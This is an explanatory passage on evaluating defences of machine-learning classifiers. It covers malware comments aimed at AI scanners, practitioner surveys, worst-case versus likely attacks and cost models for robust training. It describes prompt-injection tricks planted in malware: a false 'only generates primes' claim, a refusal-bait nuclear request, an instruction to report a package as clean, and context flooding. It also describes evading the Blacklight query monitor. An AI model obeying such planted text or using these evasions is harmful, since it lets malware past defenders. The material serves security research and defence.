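*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes 84 malware samples that contain text meant to mislead such a model. The samples belong to four families and date from January 2025 to July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment, a line that the computer ignores when it runs the script. The comment claims that AI systems need not analyse the file because it only generates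 prime numbers, though the script contains no code for doing so.

This is the easiest kind of evasion attack. Adding a comment cannot break the script, and attackers don't need a surrogate, any queries or even the model's name. They only have to guess that a model will read the file. Other attackers can also copy the comment without understanding it. In the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people upload files for scanning, Talos found the same comment word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

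A group with more serious aims has used a similar trick. In September 2026, *GuardBreaker*, published on the security company ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop before reaching the malicious code, which installed a program for delivering further malware. The group already had experience adapting to defenders, having checked in other recent attacks whether standard analysis tools were running. The comment shows what the group intended, but not whether the trick worked on any scanner.

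WeLiveSecurity lists further variants from attacks on shared software packages. One package included an instruction to report it as clean. Another repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the harmful part.

In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. But the model can read the attacker's message only if it is in plain text, so any other tool can find it too. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about spyware. Conventional checks, such as rules that search for known patterns, still work, and the trick mainly threatens systems that naively let a language model decide first.

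A simple calculation suggests why attackers bother anyway. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious scripts, and a comment rescues 35% of those it would have caught. (The 90% is invented, and the second figure assumes that the Talos result carries over.) The share that gets through rises from 10% to

10% + (0.35 × 90%) = 41.5%.

Suppose some defenders also search for such comments and block every script that has one. Adding the comment still helps the attacker until about 76% of defenders do this, when the average success rate falls back to 10%. It takes almost no effort to add, so the attacker needs very little evidence that it works.

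These cases show that some attackers deliberately target the model rather than getting past it by chance, which is consistent with the finding that real attackers rarely compute gradients. Even a group that attacks targets in a war chose a method that takes a minute, so an evaluator can't assume that a well-resourced attacker will use a sophisticated attack. If the phishing detector included a language model that read the text of each page, hidden instructions would be among the first attacks to test, since a phisher could copy them as easily as those four actors did.

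The 84 samples do not measure how common the technique is. Talos collects them by searching for text that addresses an AI model, so its collection would not include malware that fooled a model in some other way.

### What practitioners report

The people who build and run ML systems are another source of evidence. Early surveys mostly found that they gave attacks little thought. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five studies from 2020 to 2022, including one that covered 28 companies and found that most participants did not know how to respond to an attack on an ML system. Some practitioners had thought about the problem and still gave it low priority. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos asked "why prioritize this one?", pointing out that many attacks that were more common already got past detection.

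In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered or worried about. Some reported real cases of evasion and poisoning. Practitioners' prior knowledge of ML security influenced how they saw the threat, and organisations' defences depended partly on whether they expected to be targeted. Low concern in a company may therefore reflect what its staff know about ML security as well as the danger they face.

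*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of what outsiders could do to practitioners' systems. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners responded, about one in seven of them in cybersecurity. The paper compares their answers with the access that published attacks require.

Only 4.1% of participants described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion, meaning that outsiders could obtain the model and submit inputs to it. For black-box evasion, which requires only that outsiders can submit inputs and see outputs, the share was 34.6%. Almost half (48.1%) said outsiders could not query the model. These percentages are of the whole sample, including the quarter of participants who left at least one question about access unanswered, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

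The researchers also compared how many queries outsiders could make with how many the attacks need. About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, about 16% allowed an unlimited number, and only 4.8% set the limit between 100 and 1,000. Most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume an impractical number of queries. The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more, and about 24% of participants allowed at least that many.

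Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. This is plausible for attacks that need the model itself, but less convincing for evasion in general, since a third of the systems met the black-box conditions and a phisher who crops a logo needs only to publish a page. The survey also covers only the access routes that operators know about. An operator who had never considered surrogate models, for example, might well report that outsiders had no useful access.

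The most recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited through a 2023 conference. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in ML projects, but that doesn't mean anybody had attacked them. Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on ML, while a background in ML made no clear difference. With six comparisons on 12 people, some of these results could easily be due to chance, although they fit the earlier finding that people's knowledge affects how concerned they are.

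### When silence is evidence

All these sources record attacks that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Successful evasion is hard to notice because the classifier's mistake looks like a normal decision. A company that notices an attack has little reason to publish the details, which would embarrass it and help other attackers. Apruzzese's team could study the 100 phishing pages only because a company gave them access to its logs.

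Whether a lack of reports should reassure an evaluator depends on how likely it is that someone would have seen the attack. Let u be the evaluator's initial estimate of the probability that attackers use a certain method, and d the probability that someone would have seen and reported it if they did. If nobody has reported it, the estimate should change to

u′ = u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)].

Suppose the evaluator's initial estimate is 50%. If anyone looking would almost certainly have found the attack (d = 90%), the estimate falls to 9%. If hardly anyone could have seen it (d = 5%), the estimate falls only to 49%.

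If a thorough search for hidden messages in malware found none, that would be strong evidence that attackers rarely use them, because the text stays readable in every stored sample and researchers can search old collections for it. Failing to find phishing pages with faint computed changes would be weaker evidence. When the detector confidently allows such a page, no analyst reviews it, and even an analyst who did could not tell how the phisher had made it.

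Nobody has a good estimate of d for ML systems in general. Grosse and colleagues tried to estimate it in their 2023 survey by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested guessing, so the researchers discarded them.

A defender can raise d by checking a random sample of the classifier's decisions by hand. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits for every ML system because they limit how many attacks could be going unseen. For the phishing detector, analysts would sample the pages that it had confidently allowed, which the 2022 study did not include. If a share r of those pages were phishing, the probability of finding none in a random sample of n would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that is about 5%, so finding no phishing in 3,000 pages would make a share above 0.1% unlikely.

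Even 0.1% could still mean many attacks. If the detector allows 300,000 pages a month, 0.1% of them is 300, three times the number of evasive pages that Apruzzese's team analysed.

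## Should an evaluation test the worst attack or the likely one?

As far as anyone can tell, phishers mostly crop and blur logos, so an evaluator might test the phishing detector against only those changes. Many researchers would reject that evaluation because it would not reveal what a better-informed attacker could do. Others think these researchers spend too much time on attackers who may not exist.

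### The case for the worst attack

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the attacker cannot see the model's parameters.

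The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the number by subtraction.

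Testing the worst case also finds rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker will search for one deliberately.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner tested such an attacker in an earlier paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against it. They now discourage other researchers from citing that paper as a precedent.

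Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing resources when they tested 12 language-model defences, most of which they broke, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They accept that a defence can rely on an attack needing a lot of computation, as encryption does, but think the attack must need more than current technology can provide. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys per second would take about ten billion billion years. By contrast, if an attacker can break a defence in 24 hours with eight graphics processors, and each rents for $2 an hour, the attack costs $384.

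That fee would still stop a spammer who earns a few cents per post. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that no system is foolproof, so the purpose of security mechanisms is to raise the attacker's costs. On that view, a $384 attack is a partial success for the defender, at least until someone turns it into reusable software.

### The case for the likely attack

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes too small for anyone to notice. They found no compelling example, although well over fifty recent papers had proposed defences against small changes. A common example in these papers was an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge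 of machine learning and works every time, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. Defences against small changes often make this attack easier. In a CIFAR-10 experiment reported in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, adversarial training cut a model's error rate under the PGD attack from 97.8% to 48.4%, but raised its error rate on unaltered images from 6.9% to 17.4%, so a test set attack would succeed two and a half times as often.

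Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost per input of an ordinary model and a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, p the share of inputs that are attacks, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error on an attack. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs:

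ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when z < pA, where z is the accuracy lost to robustness, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness must reduce accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, even before counting the extra cost of training. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against robust models. They still consider "lab" threat models useful for learning what classifiers can and cannot do, but want researchers to develop separate threat models for deployed products.

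The CIFAR-10 model lost far more accuracy than that. Given the measured error rates, the robust version makes fewer errors overall only if PGD attacks make up more than 17.5% of inputs.

Apruzzese and colleagues defend research on attackers with limited knowledge, who are a likely threat to real products. They think it unfair to reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge. One of their reviewers thought defences that hold up when an attacker can only send queries were reasonable, but asked them to separate these from defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. They called the observation legitimate and agreed that a defence against an attacker with perfect knowledge would be better, but argued that a defence against a likely attacker can still be useful.

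The reviewer's distinction removes much of the conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle. An evaluator can assume that a phisher knows the detector matches logos but has no copy of the model and sees only the blocklist.

### Likely attackers change, and so do the estimates

Results from testing likely attacks can become outdated because a successful defence makes those attacks less likely. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which some participants built malware detectors and others then tried to evade them. The winning defence stopped 77% of the malware submitted by the attackers. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector, including that one, by hiding each malicious program inside another program. The 77% figure measures how well the defence did against the average contestant. Once the winners' method became public, other attackers could copy it,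 and the average would no longer be a good guide.

An evaluator who favours likely attacks can reply that the forecast should include these reactions. Starting from the blurred and cropped logos that phishers use today, the evaluator can ask what the same people would try next with the same skills and access. This is still much narrower than allowing every possible attack, but it depends on the evaluator's imagination. The contest's organisers might well have overlooked a trick as simple as the winners'.

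Estimates of likelihood are also easy to manipulate. In the CIFAR-10 example, the robust model was worthwhile only if at least 17.5% of inputs were attacked, assuming all errors cost the same. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to 2.1%. A company that wants to avoid the expense of robust training can assume equal costs, while a company selling robust models can assume a ratio of ten, and an outsider may be unable to show that either is wrong. Raff and colleagues say the costs could differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

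An evaluation can show results for every possible attack rate instead of choosing one. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both Gilmer's paper and Carlini's, recommends this, though here he disagrees with the rest of Gilmer's team. He thinks it is too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. He points to a graph that compares three image models at every rate. One defended model beats the undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The other defended model is never the best choice, so a reader can reject it without knowing how common attacks are.

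### Strong tests can miss easy attacks

A worst-case evaluation finds the worst attack only among those that the threat model allows. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the best defence then available for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break it with small changes to each pixel. Gilmer's team left the digits readable and changed only the background, by any amount, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and caused an error after a median of six queries.

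Carlini and colleagues agree that small-change threat models are "highly limited" and don't match real threats. They defend these models as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. This follows if the realistic attacker can do everything the small-change attacker can, but a phisher can't, because phishers know far less about the classifier, though they have more freedom to change the page. A detector could therefore fail the small-change test and still stop most phishers, or pass it and miss a cropped logo.

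Strict tests can also lead researchers to discard useful defences. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that reviewers expect defences to be almost perfect, yet let attack papers assume that the attacker has generous access. Its example is an attack on a system that detects improper access to hospital records. The more realistic version assumes the attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows 30% of a week's record requests, or nearly 25,000. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day would personally account for about 140 that week.

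The same paper describes a defence that a strict evaluator would call broken. The researchers added Blacklight, which raises an alarm when queries resemble one another, to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Without it, PGD eventually fooled the model in all 100 trials, after an average of 21 queries. With it, the attacker won only 7 trials before setting off the alarm. The researchers then adapted the attack by sending harmless images between the attack steps, so that Blacklight, which remembered the last 50 queries, would forget the earlier ones:

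| Rounds of harmless queries between attack steps | Trials won by the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 7 | 14 |
| 15 | 20 |
| 35 | 25 |
| More than 35 | Almost all |

An attacker who knows how long Blacklight's memory is will therefore nearly always succeed. An attacker who doesn't know must guess. If the guess is too low, Blacklight raises the alarm and the defender can limit or block the account. If it is too high, the attacker wastes queries. The experiment assumes that every query passes through the monitored system. Blacklight would offer no protection against someone with a private copy of the model, and an attacker could spread queries over several accounts unless the system compares queries across accounts.

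### What a secret is worth

Keeping Blacklight's memory length secret is useful, but an attacker might discover it by trial and error. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured the value of hiding something simpler, whether a model has any defence against adversarial examples at all.

Their attacker cannot query the target and prepares the attack on a surrogate, which may be defended or undefended. The researchers tried nine attacks on a collection of 181 image models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target. These are the targets' error rates on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack:

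| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the defender a low one. If the defender has to reveal its choice of model first, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The defender then does better with the defended model, which has an error rate of 36.41%.

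If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of using the undefended model. The attacker gains nothing from either surrogate over the other when

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q),

which gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy is therefore worth 0.34 percentage points. It helped the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy was worth 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

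These gains are small because a sensible attacker already expects a defence. In the ImageNet game above, the attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. An attacker who wrongly expects no defence loses much more. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended models by 17.2 points when prepared on a defended surrogate, but by only 3.4 points when prepared on an undefended one. Published tests of such attacks have mostly used undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues calculate that these tests can understate the damage to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73, so an evaluator who assumes the attacker won't expect a defence may be badly misled.

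The result can also be reconciled with Kerckhoffs's principle. In this game, a transparent defender must announce one definite choice. A defender who instead published the probabilities but hid each random draw would lose nothing, because the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues allow this kind of secret. The experiments do not cover attackers who can query the target, or the effect of revealing which defence the target uses.

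### Two questions about the same defence

Much of the dispute arises because people are trying to answer different questions. To check whether a designer's claim about a defence is true, an evaluator needs the strongest attack that the claim allows. One reliable success refutes the claim, even if few people would ever attempt that attack. An evaluator who is instead deciding whether the defender would be better off deploying the defence needs to know how likely different attacks are, how much harm they would do to the defender, how much money the defence would cost, and how many extra errors it would cause.

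Both sides largely accept that the choice depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues write that a test of a spam filter against outsiders should look very different from a test of the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is legitimate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge and for companies to put common threats first. They describe an online argument in which the security company Sophos was concerned with large-scale attacks, while the researcher Battista Biggio wanted to expose blind spots in a type of model. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both had a point but were "not talking about the same thing".

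An evaluator can help answer both questions by reporting the attacker's success at several budgets, much as the survival curves for phishing sites did. Here are invented results for two defences of the phishing detector, showing the share of pages that get through:

| Attacker's spending per page | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5% | 20% |
| $500 | 60% | 25% |
| $5,000 | 100% | 90% |

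If the designers claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with $5,000, the last row shows that both claims are false. The choice between the defences also depends on the other rows. Suppose 90% of phishing pages come from phishers who spend $50, 9% from those who spend $500 and 1% from those who spend $5,000. Defence A lets through 10.9% of pages and defence B 21.2%, so A looks better. But A gives phishers a strong reason to spend more. If the share of pages from $500 phishers rises to 54% and the share from $50 phishers falls to 45%, A lets through 35.7% and B 23.4%.

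If phishers who spend $5,000 produce 1% of pages, B is better whenever those who spend $500 produce more than 29.5%. The evaluator only has to judge whether the $500 group's share will be above or below that figure. If expensive attacks also do more damage, the evaluator can weight each row by the expected loss.

Each figure in the table shows only what the evaluator's own attacks achieved, and a better attack might succeed with less money. Costs also fall when someone publishes a tool, so an attack in the $5,000 row may move to the $50 row within a year. Researchers who favour worst-case tests therefore give more weight to the last row than today's attackers seem to justify. Their opponents answer that every defence fails at some budget, and that money spent on the last row can't be spent on the first. The two sides disagree partly about how fast attacks spread, which evidence could settle,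 and partly about who should bear the burden of proof when that evidence is missing.

### Language models make both questions harder

To test the strongest allowed attack, an evaluator must define success and decide what the attacker may do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that researchers can't do either clearly for large language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the changes to the image stay within a set limit. A jailbreak has to produce a "harmful" answer, and nobody has a formal definition of harmful.

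Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

Deciding how to limit the attacker is just as difficult. Allowing only small changes to the input makes little sense for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the user typed. But if the evaluation allows any prompt, an attack can succeed by asking the model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt, which reveals no new weakness.

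The search for strong attacks is also less reliable for text, because gradients work poorly on words, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts. People have often found better attacks than programs have. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that automated attacks typically fall well short of 100% success even against undefended models. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, although AI agents have since devised stronger attacks.

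Companies also change their models without notice and add undisclosed filters. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but object that it stops outsiders from testing the products rigorously or repeating earlier tests. They think that newer models may resist typical attacks better than older ones, but that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They want researchers to say whether they are demonstrating a real danger or studying a precisely defined problem, and to judge each paper by that purpose.

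A phishing detector that uses a language model to read pages still answers "phishing" or "legitimate", so an evaluator can count its errors without needing a person or another model to grade the answers. But a phisher can hide any instruction in the text of a page, and no norm bound or list of edits covers all the possibilities. An evaluator who reports that hidden instructions failed should therefore also report how many the testers tried, how long they worked and whether they could see the detector's answers.

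## When should a defender prepare for attacks not yet seen?

An evaluation may find an attack that would get past the phishing detector but that no phisher seems to use. The defender can build a defence straight away (proactive) or wait until the attack appears (reactive). Building it straight away may mean spending effort on an attack that never comes, but if the defender waits, phishers will steal some passwords before the defence is ready.

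### Two cycles of attack and defence

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes reactive defence as a cycle. The attacker studies the classifier and changes the input to evade it. The defender collects the new samples and either retrains the classifier on them or adds features that help detect them. Then the attacker starts again with the updated classifier. For example, a spammer who finds that a filter blocks the word "cheap" can write "che4p" until the defender updates the filter to block that spelling too.

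Before releasing a classifier, a defender following the proactive cycle models the attacker, simulates the attacks that seem most relevant, measures the damage, designs countermeasures and then attacks the new design. Biggio and colleagues expect this to slow the reactive cycle, because attackers will need more time, skill and money to find the next weakness. They concede that the proactive cycle can't account for what the defender doesn't know about the attacker, or for later changes in the attacker's behaviour.

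The history of image spam, as told by Biggio and colleagues, shows how hard it is to plan several moves ahead. In 2006 spammers began sending their messages as pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded with software that extracted the text, and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers immediately defeated both by adding random noise to the pictures. Researchers then trained classifiers on the visual features of the images. Spammers might have responded by imitating the colours and detail of ordinary photographs, but image spam declined instead. Biggio and colleagues are not sure why. The classifiers may have helped, but pictures also took longer to make than text and used more bandwidth. A defender who had prepared for imitation photographs would probably have wasted the effort.

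### Adding likelihood and cost

In a later version of the proactive cycle, by Biggio and Roli, the designer develops a countermeasure if the simulated attack has a relevant impact. Apruzzese and colleagues object that a high-impact attack may still be very unlikely. They want the defender to consider costs at every step. The attacker's cost and benefit determine how likely the attack is. Its likelihood and the damage it would do determine the risk, which is high if the attack is both likely and very damaging, low if it is neither, and mild if it is only one of them. The defender then compares the risk with the cost of building, running and maintaining the countermeasure:

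| | Cheap countermeasure | Expensive countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | Yes | Maybe |
| **Low risk** | Maybe | No |

Cropped logos are a likely and damaging attack on the phishing detector, and retraining the logo classifier on them requires few resources, so the defender should do it. Pixel changes computed on a surrogate model could do as much damage but are much less likely, so the risk is mild, and adversarial training requires many resources. The defender can't decide such cases from the grid alone and needs numerical estimates.

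The defender also has to estimate their own losses separately from the attacker's gains. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the two can differ. A phisher might sell a password for a few dollars, while the bank spends hundreds refunding the customer.

### When does a robust model pay for itself?

The previous section compared an ordinary model with a robust one when all errors cost the same. The comparison by Raff and colleagues also works when they don't. As before, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, z the accuracy lost by making the model robust, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error on an attack. The robust model is cheaper if

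cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z) < cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

Subtracting cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) and cₐp(1 − A) from both sides leaves

z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp] < cₐpA,

and dividing by the bracket gives the largest loss of accuracy that the defender should accept:

z < cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the limits are:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an error on an attack, relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
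|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.95 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.0095 points |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.94 points |
| 1% | 100 | 47.7 points |

Defending against an attack that is a hundred times rarer but does a hundred times more damage justifies almost the same loss of accuracy. The decision therefore depends on both frequency and damage, and a defender who knows only that attacks are rare can't yet rule out a robust model.

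Training adds a further cost. According to Raff and colleagues, an ordinary model can cost anything from $40 to $100,000 to train, and a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The defender pays this again at every retraining. If D is the extra cost of training and N the number of inputs the model classifies before the next retraining, the robust model pays for itself only if

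N × {cₐpA − z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]} > D.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the phishing detector checks 900,000 pages a quarter and 0.1% of them are attacks. An ordinary error costs $1, an error on an attack costs $100, and the robust model loses 2 points of accuracy. The robust model saves about 7.3 cents a page, or $65,700 a quarter. If the ordinary model costs $40 to train and the robust one costs 1,000 times as much, the robust model's $40,000 training cost is less than the quarter's savings. If the ordinary model costs $1,000 to train, even a hundredfold increase brings the cost to $100,000, which is more than the savings.

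### Nine combinations of attack and knowledge

The share of attacks is usually the hardest of these figures to find. Raff and colleagues offer rough values for three types of attack and three levels of knowledge. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its defences and has the training data. The gray-box attacker knows some of this and has limited contact with the system. The black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. "Inversion" here covers both stealing a model and extracting its training data. Each cell gives their verdict, followed by their estimate of the share of inputs that would be attacks:

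| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Unrealistic (about 0) | Unrealistic (about 0) | Impractical (about 0) |
| **Inversion** | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (about 0) |
| **Evasion** | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (about 0) |

"Realistic" attacks have a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would be an important defence against them. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but the defender can stop them by other means. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the defender is negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that the attacker would need unreasonable resources to get it.

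Raff and colleagues based these entries on the scenarios and their own judgment, not on counts of attacks, and meant them for an average company. Their main argument for the last column is that an attacker with so much access has easier options. For example, someone able to secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. This argument fails when the defender gives the information away, as Google did by publishing the parameters of Magika, Gmail's file-type classifier. Raff and colleagues make a similar exception for products that attackers can take apart at home. A phishing detector that belongs in the first two columns when it runs on a vendor's server would move to the third if it ran inside a browser.

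Even when an attack is realistic, a robust model is only one way to prepare for it. A defender can make poisoning harder by cryptographically signing each training example and its label, so that later changes can be detected. Against evasion, Raff and colleagues suggest asking users to register with a credit card, adding handwritten rules, and retraining often enough that an attack soon goes out of date. Phishers don't register with the detector, but the defender could write a rule that sends every login page on a day-old web address to an analyst. Such measures also have drawbacks, including extra work for staff and inconvenience for honest users, but they don't require a less accurate model.

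### Two assumptions that matter

The break-even formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. (Raff and colleagues also describe the robust model as stopping every attack, which is more optimistic than their own equation.) Both assumptions make robustness look more valuable than it is. A defender with test results can replace them. Let Δacc be the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs and Δrob the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. The robust model has the lower expected cost of errors if

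cₐ × p × Δrob > cₙ × (1 − p) × Δacc.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment from the previous section, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 49.4 points. With that gain, the largest acceptable loss falls from 0.95 points to 0.50 if all errors are equally harmful and attacks make up 1% of inputs. Raff and colleagues also cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If the ordinary model already stops two-thirds of attacks, a robust model with about 95% accuracy can gain only 28 points, which lowers the acceptable loss to about 0.28 points.

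The formula also assumes that the share of attacks stays the same whichever model the defender chooses. But if attackers discover that every attempt fools the ordinary model, they will make more attempts. If the share rises from 0.01% to 1%, the acceptable loss at equal costs rises a hundredfold. A robust model may drive some attackers away, or make them switch to attacks it doesn't stop. The defender therefore needs to estimate the share of attacks under each model, and today's logs can provide at most one of those estimates.

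### A game between attacker and defender

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, by Samsinger and colleagues, describes a game in which each side's choice depends on the other's. In the simplest version, the defender uses either an ordinary or a robust model, and the adversary either attacks or doesn't. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The adversary controls at most a share r of the inputs.

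The defender wants to classify as many inputs as possible correctly. If the adversary attacks, the share a model gets right is

(1 − r) × acc + r × rob,

where acc is its accuracy on ordinary inputs and rob its accuracy on attacked ones. The adversary earns R₊ from a successful attack, loses R₋ from a failed one and pays O for each attempt. Attacking is profitable if the chance of success is greater than

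μ = (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋).

To see how this works, take the phisher who can write software that searches for a page the detector will allow. As before, the search costs $950, succeeds 60% of the time against the ordinary detector and earns $2,000 when it does. Failure costs nothing extra, so μ is 47.5%. Suppose a robust detector cuts the success rate to 20% but lowers accuracy on ordinary pages from 95% to 93%, and the phisher controls 10% of all pages. Each cell shows the share of pages classified correctly, then the phisher's expected profit per attempt:

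| | Phisher attacks | Phisher doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary detector** | 89.5%, $250 | 95%, $0 |
| **Robust detector** | 91.7%, −$550 | 93%, $0 |

No pair of choices is stable. The phisher attacks the ordinary detector, so the defender switches to the robust one. The phisher then gives up, so the defender goes back to the ordinary detector, which is more accurate, and the phisher attacks again.

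The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, but both sides have to choose at random. The defender uses the ordinary detector 68.75% of the time, which makes the phisher's expected profit exactly zero. The phisher attacks just under half the time, so that attacks make up 4.8% of pages. That is the share at which the two detectors do equally well:

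Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob) = 2 / (2 + 40) = 4.8%.

The defender then classifies 92.4% of pages correctly. If the defender could convince phishers that the robust detector was permanent, accuracy would rise slightly to 93%, because attacking would no longer be worthwhile.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real attackers and defenders would reach such an equilibrium, or stay there if they did, because a small change by one side makes the other abandon its mixture. They think a simpler case is more common. Attacks usually cost little compared with what they earn, and failure rarely leads to punishment, so μ is close to zero and a rational adversary always attacks. The defender then faces the full share r. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the defender should not use the robust model when

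r ≤ Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob).

For one well-known example of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 17%. For another set of defended models, it is about 10%. In that set, the version its designers recommended was the best choice only when r was above about 30%, and two of the four versions were never the best choice. Samsinger and colleagues think r could realistically be as low as 1%, in which case none of these defended models would be worth using.

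Like the threshold in the previous section, these values assume that all errors are equally harmful, and they fall if errors on attacks are more harmful. The game also assumes that the adversary has only one attack and that both sides know r, though the paper admits that neither would know it in practice. Instead of changing the model, the defender can close accounts faster, which raises O, or prosecute phishers, which raises R₋. Either may end the attack without any loss of accuracy.

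### Learning from attacks instead of predicting them

All these calculations need a forecast of what attackers will do. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that under some conditions a defender can do nearly as well without a forecast.

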